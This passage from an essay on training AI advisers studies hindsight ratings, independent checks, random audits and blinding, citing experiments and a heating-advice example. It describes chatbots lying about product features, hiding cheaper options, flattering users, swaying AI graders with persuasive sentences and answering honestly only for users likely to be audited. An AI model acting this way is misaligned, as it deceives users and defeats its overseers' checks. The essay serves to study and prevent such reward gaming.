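Her state of mind affects both values because it influences what she does. The foresight value also depends on which facts she thinks are likely. Suppose an answer persuades her to buy a cheap television by convincing her that it is 90% likely to have the 8K screen she wants, when the real chance is 10%. If the right television is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value uses the real probabilities, so it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An immediate rating therefore rewards the answer for convincing her, while a hindsight rating penalizes it.

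The separate model can be wrong too. But if it doesn't see the conversation, its errors, like the weather in Ana's case, don't depend on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant can't exploit them.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight is better. If an evaluator sees the first *N* steps after the advice, everything she hasn't seen can change the comparison between two answers by at most

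γ^(*N*+1) × (best reward per step − worst reward per step) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Say that each month is worth between 0 and 1 to the user and counts 10% less than the previous month. The unseen months can then matter by up to 9 points if *N* is 0, about 2.5 if it is 12, and about 0.7 if it is 24.

The proof assumes that, apart from random mistakes, the evaluator judges the months she has seen by what they were really worth to her. That's a reasonable way to isolate the problem of forecasting, but it rules out the case where Ana has seen the whole winter and still misjudges what the advice did for her.

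### Shopping with a chatbot

In the main experiments, a chatbot advised a customer on three products. It could see each product's price and eight features. The customer couldn't see the features, and in some versions couldn't see the prices either. She needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the cheapest product that had it. She then bought one product or none.

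The researchers scored the customer's decision using a formula they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails her requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the price of the cheapest product that does, divided by the price she paid. In one scenario, she required 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, didn't specify the resolution. The $1,438 set scores 1 and the $1,860 set scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, so she bought it. After training with hindsight, the chatbot recommended the $1,438 set.

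A larger language model played the customer, predicted the results and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. In one set of runs, training on immediate judgments led to an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true utility of −0.71. Training with hindsight led to a rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model being trained supplied the predictions, which were less accurate.

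Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people. They used 10 scenarios and assigned 20 people to each, half to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and got replies the chatbot had generated in advance. They decided what to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

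| Average | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The later ratings showed a large difference, in the same direction as true utility. Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility, but the researchers found no such relationship for the other chatbot. How far a developer can trust an immediate rating therefore depends partly on what the model has already been trained to say.

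The differences are too large to be explained by chance variation among these participants. But ten scenarios is a small sample of possible conversations, and everyone assigned to a chatbot in a given scenario got replies from the same prepared set. The study took about five minutes, so no participant used a television over time.

### What buyers didn't have to work out

The buyers' second rating is a hindsight rating, like Ana's in April, but the researchers told the buyers whether the product met the requirement, while Ana has to work out from a bill whether the advice saved her money. The researchers had also chosen the requirement, so the chatbot had little room to persuade buyers that some other feature mattered more. And no buyer could blame herself for the lack of an 8K screen, because whether a television has one doesn't depend on how carefully its owner follows instructions.

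Together, these features of the study removed most of the interpretation a user would normally have to do. The study is good evidence that telling people a fact corrects their ratings of an adviser who lied about it, but much weaker evidence about ratings of results that people have to interpret for themselves.

People who bought nothing had no new information when they gave their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly says that no television in the shop has an 8K screen, the customer leaves with a true utility of 0 when she could have had 1, and she doesn't learn of the mistake. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the user was in the same position after the model talked her out of her trip.

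*RLHS* includes an example of a chatbot that misled a buyer even though it was trained with hindsight. The customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably the cheapest one. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but she couldn't see the prices. The chatbot told her that the $950 machine was the only one that met her requirement, and she bought it. If she then learned only that it did have adjustable racks, she'd have reason to be satisfied, though she had paid $180 more than necessary. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this form of hindsight, which they call partial, might still encourage a chatbot to deceive customers about prices or hide them, because the evaluator learns nothing about the products the customer didn't buy.

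The comparison case here is a dishwasher in the same shop, so the remedy is simple. In a further test, "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator the full set of information, aligned satisfaction with true utility. For Ana, oracle hindsight would have to include the same winter in the same house without the three measures. A simulator could estimate how that winter would have gone, but Ana can't look it up.

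The value in the theory also differs from the rating in the experiments. The theory scores what happens to the user by her preferences θ, which stay fixed whatever the assistant writes. In the experiments, the evaluator considers both the simulated result and the earlier conversation. The satisfaction scale in the simulated customer's prompt covers the service, and reserves a 5 for clear, comprehensive answers and an excellent interaction, as well as accurate information. In symbols, the theory rewards U(result; θ), while the experiments reward something more like R(result, *z*), where *z* is the state of mind that the answer helped to create. The conversation can therefore still affect the rating even if the model that predicts the result never sees it.

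### Ana in October and in April

Delaying the rating can change which answer does best, as in Ana's example. Suppose that in October she would rate a plan by how much she expects to save. Answer A, which forecasts £100, would beat answer B, which forecasts £30, and a version of A that promised £300 would beat both. By April, Ana has followed the £300 version and saved £120, which is £180 less than she expected, so under the formula used earlier she gives it the lowest possible rating.

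So a hindsight rating removes the reward for promising too much, at least when Ana can see from her bill that the promise was false. But B's lead of 4.4 to 3.4 was already a lead in hindsight ratings. Under that formula, asking in April instead of October replaces an incentive to forecast too much with an incentive to forecast too little. If low forecasts don't raise ratings, the delay is a clearer improvement, because it penalizes high forecasts without rewarding low ones.

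Delaying the rating doesn't expose B's inflated comparison case either way, because nothing on Ana's April bill contradicts it. A warning that the measures work only if she keeps to the schedule can also raise her rating in April, when she is looking for a reason that the bill is high. So can a suggestion that she count her sense of control as the real achievement. These sentences may do little for an October rating, because there isn't yet a disappointing result to explain. A developer who switched from immediate to hindsight ratings could therefore strengthen the model's incentive to write them.

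### When real users rate again

Outside experiments like these, users have to notice and interpret results without a researcher's help. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again later. The second request appears when the user opens an email that is on the same topic as the conversation and shares enough words with it, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. The user may have acted on the advice, but the email doesn't confirm it.

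Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 and fell in 20. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and since the researchers tested five qualities, one result at that level could easily be chance. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework, which has a quicker and clearer result than most advice.

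The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, and one of them told her it had been repealed. She lowered her rating because someone else told her the fact, much as the researchers did for the buyers. Another said that answering the study's repeated questions had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was, and that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". Noticing this may well have made her reports more accurate, but it also means that asking people about advice can change how they interpret it.

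The second request displays the original question and answer again. The participants' accounts suggest that people need to be able to reconstruct the conversation to reassess an answer, and a reminder like this can help. But it would also show Ana October's forecast again just as she decides on a rating, which is when Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu found that an expectation pulled ratings toward it.

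### Regret, and beliefs that last

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at advice that may have distorted people's judgment. The researchers analyzed conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They looked for three kinds of distortion: in users' beliefs about reality, in their value judgments and in their actions. A user's action would be distorted, for example, if she sent her partner a message that Claude wrote and that didn't reflect her values. Another language model classified each conversation by its potential for distortion and by whether it contained signs that the distortion had really occurred, which the researchers call "actualized".

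In a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.048% showed signs of actualized reality distortion and 0.018% showed signs of actualized action distortion. Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

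The share of favorable ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, but it stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the users with false beliefs appeared to act on them and still rated the conversations favorably.

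One would expect roughly this pattern if hindsight corrects ratings only when people recognize a bad result. Someone whose partner stops speaking to her after she sends Claude's message can see that something went wrong, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may interpret the trouble that follows as further proof. According to a summary of about 50 conversations with actualized reality distortion, the harms included financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble, yet most of the users kept their beliefs.

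Part of this pattern, however, comes from how the researchers detected actualized distortion. The signs of distorted action often included regret, such as a user writing "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues give this as the explanation for the low ratings. The other half of the finding probably has the same problem, because the signs of a false belief included statements like "you've opened my eyes", and a grateful user is likely to give a good rating. People who acted on bad advice without regretting it, or who regretted it and never came back to say so, would mostly go undetected.

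The study also compares different conversations rather than following the same people before and after they acted. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell which part the user was judging or how they would have rated a less distorting answer. Users choose whether to rate at all, and the classifier had to judge whether a belief was false from the conversation alone. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that high ratings and apparent harm can occur together than it does that acting on bad advice lowers ratings.

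High ratings also don't translate directly into a trained model's behavior. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit distorting answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and selected among them with one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly didn't change the share of distorting answers much. The rest of the preference model's training seems to have offset the effect of raw thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't make the model disfavor distorting answers.

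### Better without being independent

A defender of hindsight ratings can accept all of this and still recommend them, because a hindsight rating can be a much better reward than an immediate one without being an independent check. Telling people whether they got what they asked for removes some of the largest errors that lead them to rate a worse answer higher. In the human study, the chatbot trained this way raised average true utility from −0.16 to 0.43. The dishwasher customer overpaid, but her true utility was still 0.81, and she would have done far worse with a machine that didn't have the racks.

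Training with hindsight may also make a model more honest on other subjects. Liang and colleagues trained some models only on the shopping task, then gave them standard tests on other subjects. On one set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the version trained with hindsight 0.50. If a model learns from checkable claims to be truthful in general, it might also stop exaggerating what people would have paid without its advice, even though that exaggeration never shows up in the ratings. The dishwasher case is a counterexample, since that chatbot had the same kind of training, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

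This seems to me a strong case for hindsight over immediate ratings.

The case for asking users themselves is weaker, because Ana had read the answer before she described her winter, whereas the simulated results came from a model that could be run without access to it. But a simulation can only estimate how drafty Ana's front door is, because the model has no direct information about her house.

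Hindsight helps most when advice fails obviously, such as when a booking doesn't exist or a product lacks the required feature, and least with advice like Ana's, where the result is plain but the effect of the advice isn't. Further training could also erode this advantage. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims about bookings, their model learned to talk users out of booking, which a hindsight rating would penalize much less reliably than the false claims. Liang and colleagues' experiments can't show how far a model would shift toward such behavior, because their human participants rated a fact that the researchers had already established for them.

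## Checks that do not pass through the person advised

In the shopping study, the researchers could tell buyers the truth because they had the product listing, which was the same whatever the chatbot had said about it. A developer who wants a fact like that about Ana's winter has to get it from somewhere other than Ana. The gas meter is one such source. The condition it has to meet is

P(check | result, answer) = P(check | result)

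The left side is the probability of each possible reading of the check among people who had a particular result after seeing a particular answer. The right side is the same probability among everyone who had that result. If the two sides are equal for every result and answer, the check is independent of the answer, given the result.

An answer can still affect an independent check by changing the result, which is what a developer wants to reward. An independent check also doesn't have to be accurate. A meter that reads 5% low satisfies the condition as long as it reads 5% low in every house, whatever the answer said. Statisticians call an error differential if it depends on which treatment, or here which answer, a person received, so the meter's error is nondifferential. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls an error "directed" when one variable influences the measurement of another,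 as October's answer can influence April's rating.

The condition is unclear until the developer decides what counts as the result. For example, a stranger might mark a learner's Spanish exam. If the result is how well the learner speaks Spanish, a tutor who teaches tricks for multiple-choice questions can raise the mark without improving the result, so the exam isn't independent. If the learner only wanted to pass the exam, the mark is the result, so the tutor can't raise one without improving the other.

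### Holding the result fixed

The condition suggests a test: hold the result fixed, vary the text around it and see whether the score changes. This is easier to do with homework than with a winter. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, ran such a test on language models that grade mathematics. They took up to 100 questions from each of six problem sets and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. Then 14 language models scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence meant to persuade the grader. One sentence claimed that an expert had validated the response, and another that the method matched what the grader had previously approved.

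Adding persuasive sentences to wrong mathematical solutions raised the scores that AI graders gave them. Appeals to the grader's past judgments had the largest effect, in one case raising a model's average score by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Sentences about the effort behind the solution raised scores in 23 of 24 comparisons, while pleas for pity did so in only 7. These graders are old, and newer ones may be less affected. But larger models in the study weren't much less affected than smaller ones, and adding countermeasures to the graders' instructions removed only part of the effect.

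So a developer can't get an independent check just by replacing Ana's rating with one from a second model that reads the whole conversation. The second model would have to see what happened to the gas consumption without seeing the answer.

The same test sorts other checks that a developer might use:

| Check | Result it stands for | Could the answer change the score if that result stayed the same? |
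|---|---|---|
| Gas meter reading, corrected for the weather | What Ana spends on heating | Not by changing what she thinks of her winter. But advice to use electric heaters would lower the reading without necessarily lowering her costs. |
| Spanish exam marked by a stranger | How well the learner speaks Spanish | Not by flattering the learner, but teaching exam tricks could raise the mark. |
| Bank record | How much the user has saved | Not if it covers all her accounts. Otherwise the answer could lead her to move money into the one that counts. |
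| Blinded assessor, who doesn't know what advice the person got | Whether an injured knee has healed | Not if the assessor only examines the knee, but possibly if the assessor also asks how it feels. |
| Log that the user keeps | How often she exercised | Yes, for example by suggesting that a walk to the shop counts. |
| Public event that settles a forecast | Whether the forecast came true | Not if the answer stated the forecast exactly. If it was vague, someone has to decide afterwards what would have counted. |

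A log is probably more accurate than a rating in April, because the user makes each entry while she still remembers the day. But it is less independent, because she decides what to enter and has read the answer. The public event is almost completely independent, but it tests the model's knowledge more than its advice. A model could predict next winter's gas price exactly and still give Ana poor advice about her thermostat.

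A physical instrument may not be an independent check even when no one has been persuaded of anything, so researchers sometimes have to measure whether it is. Rogers, Midthune and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial*, studied a three-month program meant to make breast cancer survivors more active. The participants wore a motion sensor on the hip. Fitter people move differently, so the sensor might overestimate the energy they use, and the program could then have raised the readings by more than it raised activity. To find out, the researchers gave a subgroup water labeled with unusual isotopes, which let them work out from later urine samples how much energy each person had really used.

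The sensor's error did not differ detectably between people in the program and people who got only written materials (p = 0.86), but it made the program's effect look smaller. According to the sensor, the program raised the energy people spent on activity by 48 kilocalories a day more than the written materials did. After correction, the figure was 77. A developer who rewarded the sensor reading would underestimate good programs, but would still rank them above worse ones as long as the error shrank all their effects in about the same proportion. Rogers and colleagues consider self-reports particularly prone to error that differs between groups, and say trials use self-reports more often than sensors because they are simpler and cheaper.

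### How much blinding matters

Medical researchers have treated blinding as an established principle since about 1950. In a blinded trial, some of the people involved don't know which treatment each patient got. If the person judging the outcome doesn't know, the treatment can influence their judgment only by affecting the patient, which is the condition for independence.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome in largely the same patients, so both were assessing nearly the same results. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded ones among control patients, and 35% fewer among patients who got the experimental treatment.

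The unblinded assessments exaggerated the effect of treatment on the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by an average of 36%. If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut those odds by 20%, unblinded assessors would on average have found a cut of about 49%. Yet the two kinds of assessor agreed about 78% of patients in the typical trial, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have been enough to remove the difference. So even if a developer finds that ratings mostly agree with meter readings, bias in a few cases could still change which answer looks better.

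Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, used far more data and reached a different conclusion. They compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments across 1,153 trials and found no difference on average. When assessors judged subjective outcomes, effects were almost identical in blinded and unblinded trials, and the degree of subjectivity made no clear difference. When patients reported their own outcomes, unblinded trials exaggerated the effect by 9%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 39% exaggeration to a 34% understatement.

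Moustgaard and colleagues concluded that blinding may matter less than most researchers believe, or that their method may have missed its effect. Trials that differ in blinding also differ in other ways, which can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. The team still advised researchers to keep blinding.

A later review of 47 studies, *The impact of blinding on trial results* by Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), found that unblinded trials may overestimate benefits, though the effect was modest and most of the evidence was of low certainty. The disagreement may arise partly because researchers take more care to blind a trial when its outcome is easy to influence, so the trials left unblinded are the ones where blinding matters least. Pitre and colleagues also say that blinding has a larger effect when studies compare blinded and unblinded results within the same trial. Their pooled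 figures for assessors of yes-or-no outcomes don't clearly support this. The exaggeration was 14% within trials and 18% between trials, although it disappeared in the one between-trial comparison that adjusted for other differences.

The extremes are less disputed. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* says an unblinded assessor is unlikely to bias an objective outcome such as death. Patients' own reports are the closest thing in medicine to Ana's rating, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which reports from patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a figure of 0.23 for unblinded assessors who scored subjective outcomes on a scale. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of trials.

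As in the earlier studies of self-reports, nobody chose these treatments for their power to sway an assessor. Training an AI on an assessor's scores, however, would favor any answer that swayed the assessor. A check that depends on the judgment of someone who knows the AI's answer would therefore still be risky, even if Moustgaard and colleagues are right about the average.

A blinded assessor may also have to rely on someone who isn't blinded. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that patients can influence an outcome considerably if the assessor interviews them, and much less if the assessor inspects an X-ray. They found no significant sign of this in their 21 trials, which may have been too few to show it. If a stranger who has never seen October's answer phones Ana and asks how well the advice worked, the stranger will add no bias, but the record will still contain Ana's.

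### What a check leaves out, and what it encourages

An independent check usually covers only part of what the user wanted. Suppose the developer rewards the advice Ana gets using only her meter readings, at one point for every £50 she saves. An answer that got her to heat the house only on freezing nights might save her £400. It would earn 5.6 points more than answer A, the honest answer from the earlier example, which saved her £120. The meter doesn't measure how cold she was, which her own rating would have reflected. A living-room thermometer or a measure of damp would help, but each would cover only a little more of what she wanted.

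Besides the step tracker on a paint shaker, Byrnes imagines a system rewarded for a user's heart rate and sleep, which might force her to exercise forever and drug her to make her sleep. A system rewarded for Spanish exam results might bribe or threaten the examiner.

These examples involve different failures. With the paint shaker or the bribe, the score goes up although the user has walked no further and learned no Spanish, so the check is no longer independent. Forced exercise may leave the check independent, since the user's heart rate really does rise, but the user also wanted to be free to stop. A developer can guard against the paint shaker with a tracker that is harder to fool, but even a perfect tracker would still reward forced exercise.

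A model that only gives advice can't drug anyone, so its ways of exploiting a measure would be milder. It could suggest that Ana put small electric heaters in the rooms she uses most. She would then use less gas and more electricity, and since electricity often costs more than gas for the same heat, she might pay more overall. Someone reading the conversation would probably see nothing wrong with this advice.

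The developer could respond by counting electricity too. Byrnes accepts that this approach of training a system, seeing what it does and correcting the reward works well today, but he expects it to fail once a system can plan around the people who would correct it. He doesn't think shorter tasks would solve this, because a reward for fitness over the next hour gives up the long-term planning that made learning from consequences attractive. For a heating adviser, adding an electricity meter may well be enough, but the developer still has to notice the problem, and the advice would appear to be working if they looked only at the gas readings.

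A reward based on an independent check also gives the model an incentive to influence what the user does. An alarming forecast of gas prices may lead Ana to turn the thermostat down further than she would otherwise have chosen to. The meter reward counts all of the resulting savings in the answer's favor, whereas a rating from Ana might have reflected some of her resentment. There's nothing wrong with rewarding a clear explanation that gets her to follow good advice, since that is part of an adviser's job, but the meter reading doesn't show whether she acted because she understood the explanation or because she was frightened.

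Checks also cost money. Pitre and colleagues note that blinding takes significant resources, complicates a trial and isn't always feasible. Phoning someone or visiting her house costs more than asking her for a star rating. The loss of privacy may be harder to justify than the expense. A meter that transmits a reading every half hour can show when Ana is at home and roughly when she goes to bed, and a bank record contains much that is unrelated to the advice. Many people would reasonably refuse to share either with a chatbot's developer.

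### When satisfaction chooses the measures

Silver and Sutton propose a way to handle goals that no single measurement covers. A neural network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the environment, and combine measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. The user would also report how satisfied she was, and her feedback would adjust how the measurements are combined. They describe this as two-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements as the lower-level one. They expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of learning.

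Silver defends the idea in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. His example is the thought experiment in which a system asked to make paperclips covers the world with them. He says that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, people's distress would lead it to change its combination of measures before it got that far. He doesn't claim to have the answers, and thinks a great deal of research is still needed to make this safe.

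The scheme does help with the two sweaters. If Ana is miserable despite an excellent gas reading, her feedback can give more weight to the temperature of her living room, which more gas meter data would not have done.

But letting her feedback set the weights makes the reward depend on her report again. Suppose the reward combines two measurements, the gas she saves and the number of nights on which her thermostat recorded a lower setting. In October she reads in the model's answer that the real achievement is taking control of her energy use. By April she is pleased if she turned the thermostat down on most nights, whether or not she saved any gas. Her feedback then shifts weight from the gas measurement to the thermostat measurement, and the model learns to give advice that gets her to turn the thermostat down on many nights. Both measurements are still accurate and independent, but the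 model's answer has influenced how they are weighted.

If a few reports guide a lot of learning, an error in those reports has more influence than an error in a single rating. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the human feedback can be seen as the system's single overall objective, and the measurements as a means of pursuing it. On that reading, the scheme still rewards reports, but less directly.

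Byrnes has a different objection. He argues that if every available combination of measurements would lead a powerful system to do something dangerous, it doesn't matter how cleverly one chooses among them. That seems too pessimistic for a model that gives heating advice, since a combination of gas, electricity and indoor temperature would probably serve Ana quite well. But if some combinations are good and others bad, it matters a lot who chooses and what they have read beforehand.

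Ana could make the choice in October, before the model writes its advice, so that the advice can't influence her. For instance, she could say how many pounds a month she would pay to keep the living room one degree warmer. The disadvantage is that she might discover in January that she cares about warmth more than she thought.

### Checking some cases at random

A developer who can't afford to read every meter could read some of them. Suppose the developer bases the reward on the meter for a randomly chosen share *w* of users, and on the rating for everyone else. The meter score is

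score = 3 + (saving − 70) / 50

This resembles the formula for Ana's rating, except that a fixed £70 takes the place of the saving she expected, so a low forecast can't raise the score. Answer A saved £120 and scores 4. Answer B, which combined poor advice with an inflated comparison case and a low forecast, saved £20 and scores 2. Their ratings were 3.4 and 4.4, so their average rewards are

A: 3.4(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 3.4 + 0.6*w*

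B: 4.4(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 4.4 − 2.4*w*

A wins once *w* exceeds one third, which means checking many of the meters but far from all of them. A would need more checks to win if B exaggerated more.

Answer C, which put B's text around A's advice, is harder to deal with. It earned the top rating of 5 and saved £120, so its average reward is 5 − *w*.

| Share of users checked | A: good advice, honest text | B: poor advice, flattering text | C: good advice, flattering text |
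|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 4.40 | 5.00 |
| One in ten | 3.46 | 4.16 | 4.90 |
| One in three | 3.60 | 3.60 | 4.67 |
| One in two | 3.70 | 3.20 | 4.50 |
| All | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

C earns more reward than A unless the developer checks every user, in which case they tie. Checks don't penalize the flattering text, which still earns extra reward from any user who isn't checked. Random checks can therefore improve the model's advice without stopping it from shaping its users' interpretations.

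To discourage C, the developer would have to penalize exaggeration when a check reveals it, for example by subtracting some multiple of the amount by which the rating exceeds the meter score. C's rating exceeds its meter score by one point. If the developer checks one user in ten, the multiple has to be more than 14 for A to do better than C. A penalty that heavy would also apply to any answer that pleased Ana for a good reason the meter doesn't record, such as stopping a draft.

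The model mustn't be able to tell which users the developer will check. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study differed only in small ways, and the model still learned to treat them differently. If the developer can check only homes with a modern meter, and people with such meters tend to mention them, a model could learn to write honest answers for those users and flattering ones for the rest. It's safer to draw the sample from every kind of home, after the model has answered.

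### Correcting the average

The developer can use a small number of checks to estimate how far the ratings are off and correct them. Suppose one version of a model has a mean rating of 4.4 and another has 3.9. The developer picks 100 users of each version at random and reads their meters. On average, the meter scores are 1.6 points below those users' ratings for the higher-rated version and 0.3 points below for the other. The corrected means are 4.4 − 1.6 = 2.8 and 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6, so the version with the lower ratings gave better advice.

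In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) develop this idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. They note that, for a simple average, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) give the evaluation of language models as a typical use, with people's ratings as the trusted measurements and a machine's verdicts as the predictions. In Ana's case, the person's rating is instead the prediction that needs correcting.

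The standard error, which shows how far the corrected mean is likely to be off by chance, is

√(variance of the gap / *n* + variance of the ratings / *N*)

where the gap is the difference between a user's rating and her meter score, *n* is the number of users the developer checked and *N* is the number who only gave a rating. Say that *n* is 100 and *N* is 10,000, that the gap has a standard deviation of 1.2 and the ratings one of 1. The standard error is then √(0.0144 + 0.0001), or about 0.12. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 2.8 ± 0.24 for one version and 3.6 ± 0.24 for the other. The difference between them is 0.8 ± 0.33, so it's very unlikely to be chance. The ratings alone would have given a difference of 0.5 ± 0.03 in favor of the wrong version. With 10,000 ratings, the developer would have been very precise about the wrong quantity.

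The developer could also ignore the ratings and average the 100 meter scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15, and it would take about 155 checks to match the precision of 100 checks combined with ratings. But the advantage of combining them depends on the ratings containing some information about the savings. If they contained none, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 1.8, and the correction would be less precise than the meter scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions (here, the ratings), so it in effect ignores worthless ratings.

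But a difference of 0.8 is large, and developers often compare versions of nearly equal quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 with the same spread of scores, the developer would have to check about 2,700 users of each version. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as trusted measurements will plan for too small a sample.

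Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and a developer could easily break each of them:

- The users whose meters the developer reads have to be a random sample of all the users. If people who saved little are less willing to share their readings, the corrected mean will be too high. Averaging only the meter scores wouldn't solve this, because they come from the same willing users.
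- The predictions can't come from the data that the developer uses to correct them. Suppose the developer trains a program to predict savings from ratings and then tests it on the same homes. Its errors will look smaller than they are, and the interval will be too narrow.
- The developer needs a prediction for everyone. Users who never reply have no rating, so the corrected mean describes only the people who do.

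The correction also applies only to one version of the model. The gap was 1.6 points for one version and 0.3 for the other because they wrote different things to their users. If the developer trains the model further on ratings, the gap can grow, and last winter's correction will then be too small. The developer therefore has to take new readings for each version and wait out a winter each time.

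A corrected average also doesn't provide a reward for each answer, which training needs. It's more useful for deciding which version to release. A developer who always released the version with the higher corrected average would at least be selecting for savings at that stage, even if each version had learned from ratings.

### A baseline and neutral questions

Some easier steps make a report more accurate without making it independent. One is to record the starting point before the model gives any advice, because people can misremember it later. Conway and Ross's students, for example, recalled worse study skills than they had originally reported. Rogers and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their participants' activity before the program began.

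In October, the developer could store Ana's gas consumption and the degree days from last winter. In April, it could use them to estimate what her gas would have cost without the advice, given this winter's weather and prices, and show her that figure before she rates the advice. This would expose most of answer B's £80 exaggeration. The estimate would be poor if Ana had a baby in December and kept the house warmer, but the error wouldn't depend on what the answer said.

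The developer can record the user's standard for success along with her expectation. If she writes in October that she wants to save £100 and doesn't much care about anything else, the AI's answer can still persuade her to care about feeling in control, but the developer would have a record of the change and could ask her about it.

Another step is to have someone else ask the questions. If the chatbot that spent an hour helping a user asks her for feedback, she may feel rude giving a low rating. She has less reason to be polite on a short form from a separate organization, worded the same for every user and with no mention of how hard anyone worked on the plan. It also helps to ask about things she observed directly, such as how many nights last week she turned the thermostat down, before asking whether she thinks the advice worked.

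A neutral question can't change what Ana already believes. If the answer convinced her in October that her bill would have gone up by a third, she will sincerely tell a stranger the same thing. A developer could find out how much of this effect remains by applying the test of independence to the form itself, using homes whose meters show the same saving. If reports from those homes still varied with the text around the advice, the text might be affecting how people judged their savings. The text might also have made some homes more comfortable, which the meters wouldn't show.

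## Results that only the person can report

No instrument can measure comfort, pain, grief, the taste of a cake, or contentment with a decision. A developer who wants to reward advice for improving these must rely mainly on what the user reports after reading the answer. The answer can change both the experience and how she describes it.

### Why medicine asks the patient

The Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and what they may claim on the label. Its 2009 guidance for those companies, *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, defines a patient-reported outcome as any report on a patient's health that comes directly from the patient, without interpretation by a doctor or anyone else. It recommends such reports for whatever the patient knows best.

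Researchers often test a questionnaire by comparing it with a measure they already trust. For instance, they can compare answers about sleep with an overnight recording from a sleep laboratory. The FDA explains that no such comparison is possible for a symptom that only the patient knows about. If a patient said her head hurt and a scan showed nothing, we'd normally conclude that the scan had missed something.

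Nobody else can answer for the person who took the advice. The FDA discourages proxy reports, in which someone else answers as if they were the patient. For example, an observer can't validly report how much pain a baby feels, but can report behavior that seems to be caused by pain.

More recent guidance, the FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on how a person feels, functions or survives, so feeling better counts as a benefit in itself. It treats ratings of pain or nausea as direct measures of what matters to patients, whereas a six-minute walking test is indirect evidence of how well someone moves around in daily life. But a footnote adds that even a direct measure can contain errors and involve the patient's interpretation.

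The FDA's 2009 guidance warns that trials in which patients know their treatment are rarely adequate to support claims based on their reports. Patients who know they are getting the real drug may overestimate its benefit, and those who know they aren't may underreport an improvement. The FDA's remedy is blinding, but a developer can't blind a user to an AI's advice, because she has to read it to follow it.

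### When the person's scale changes

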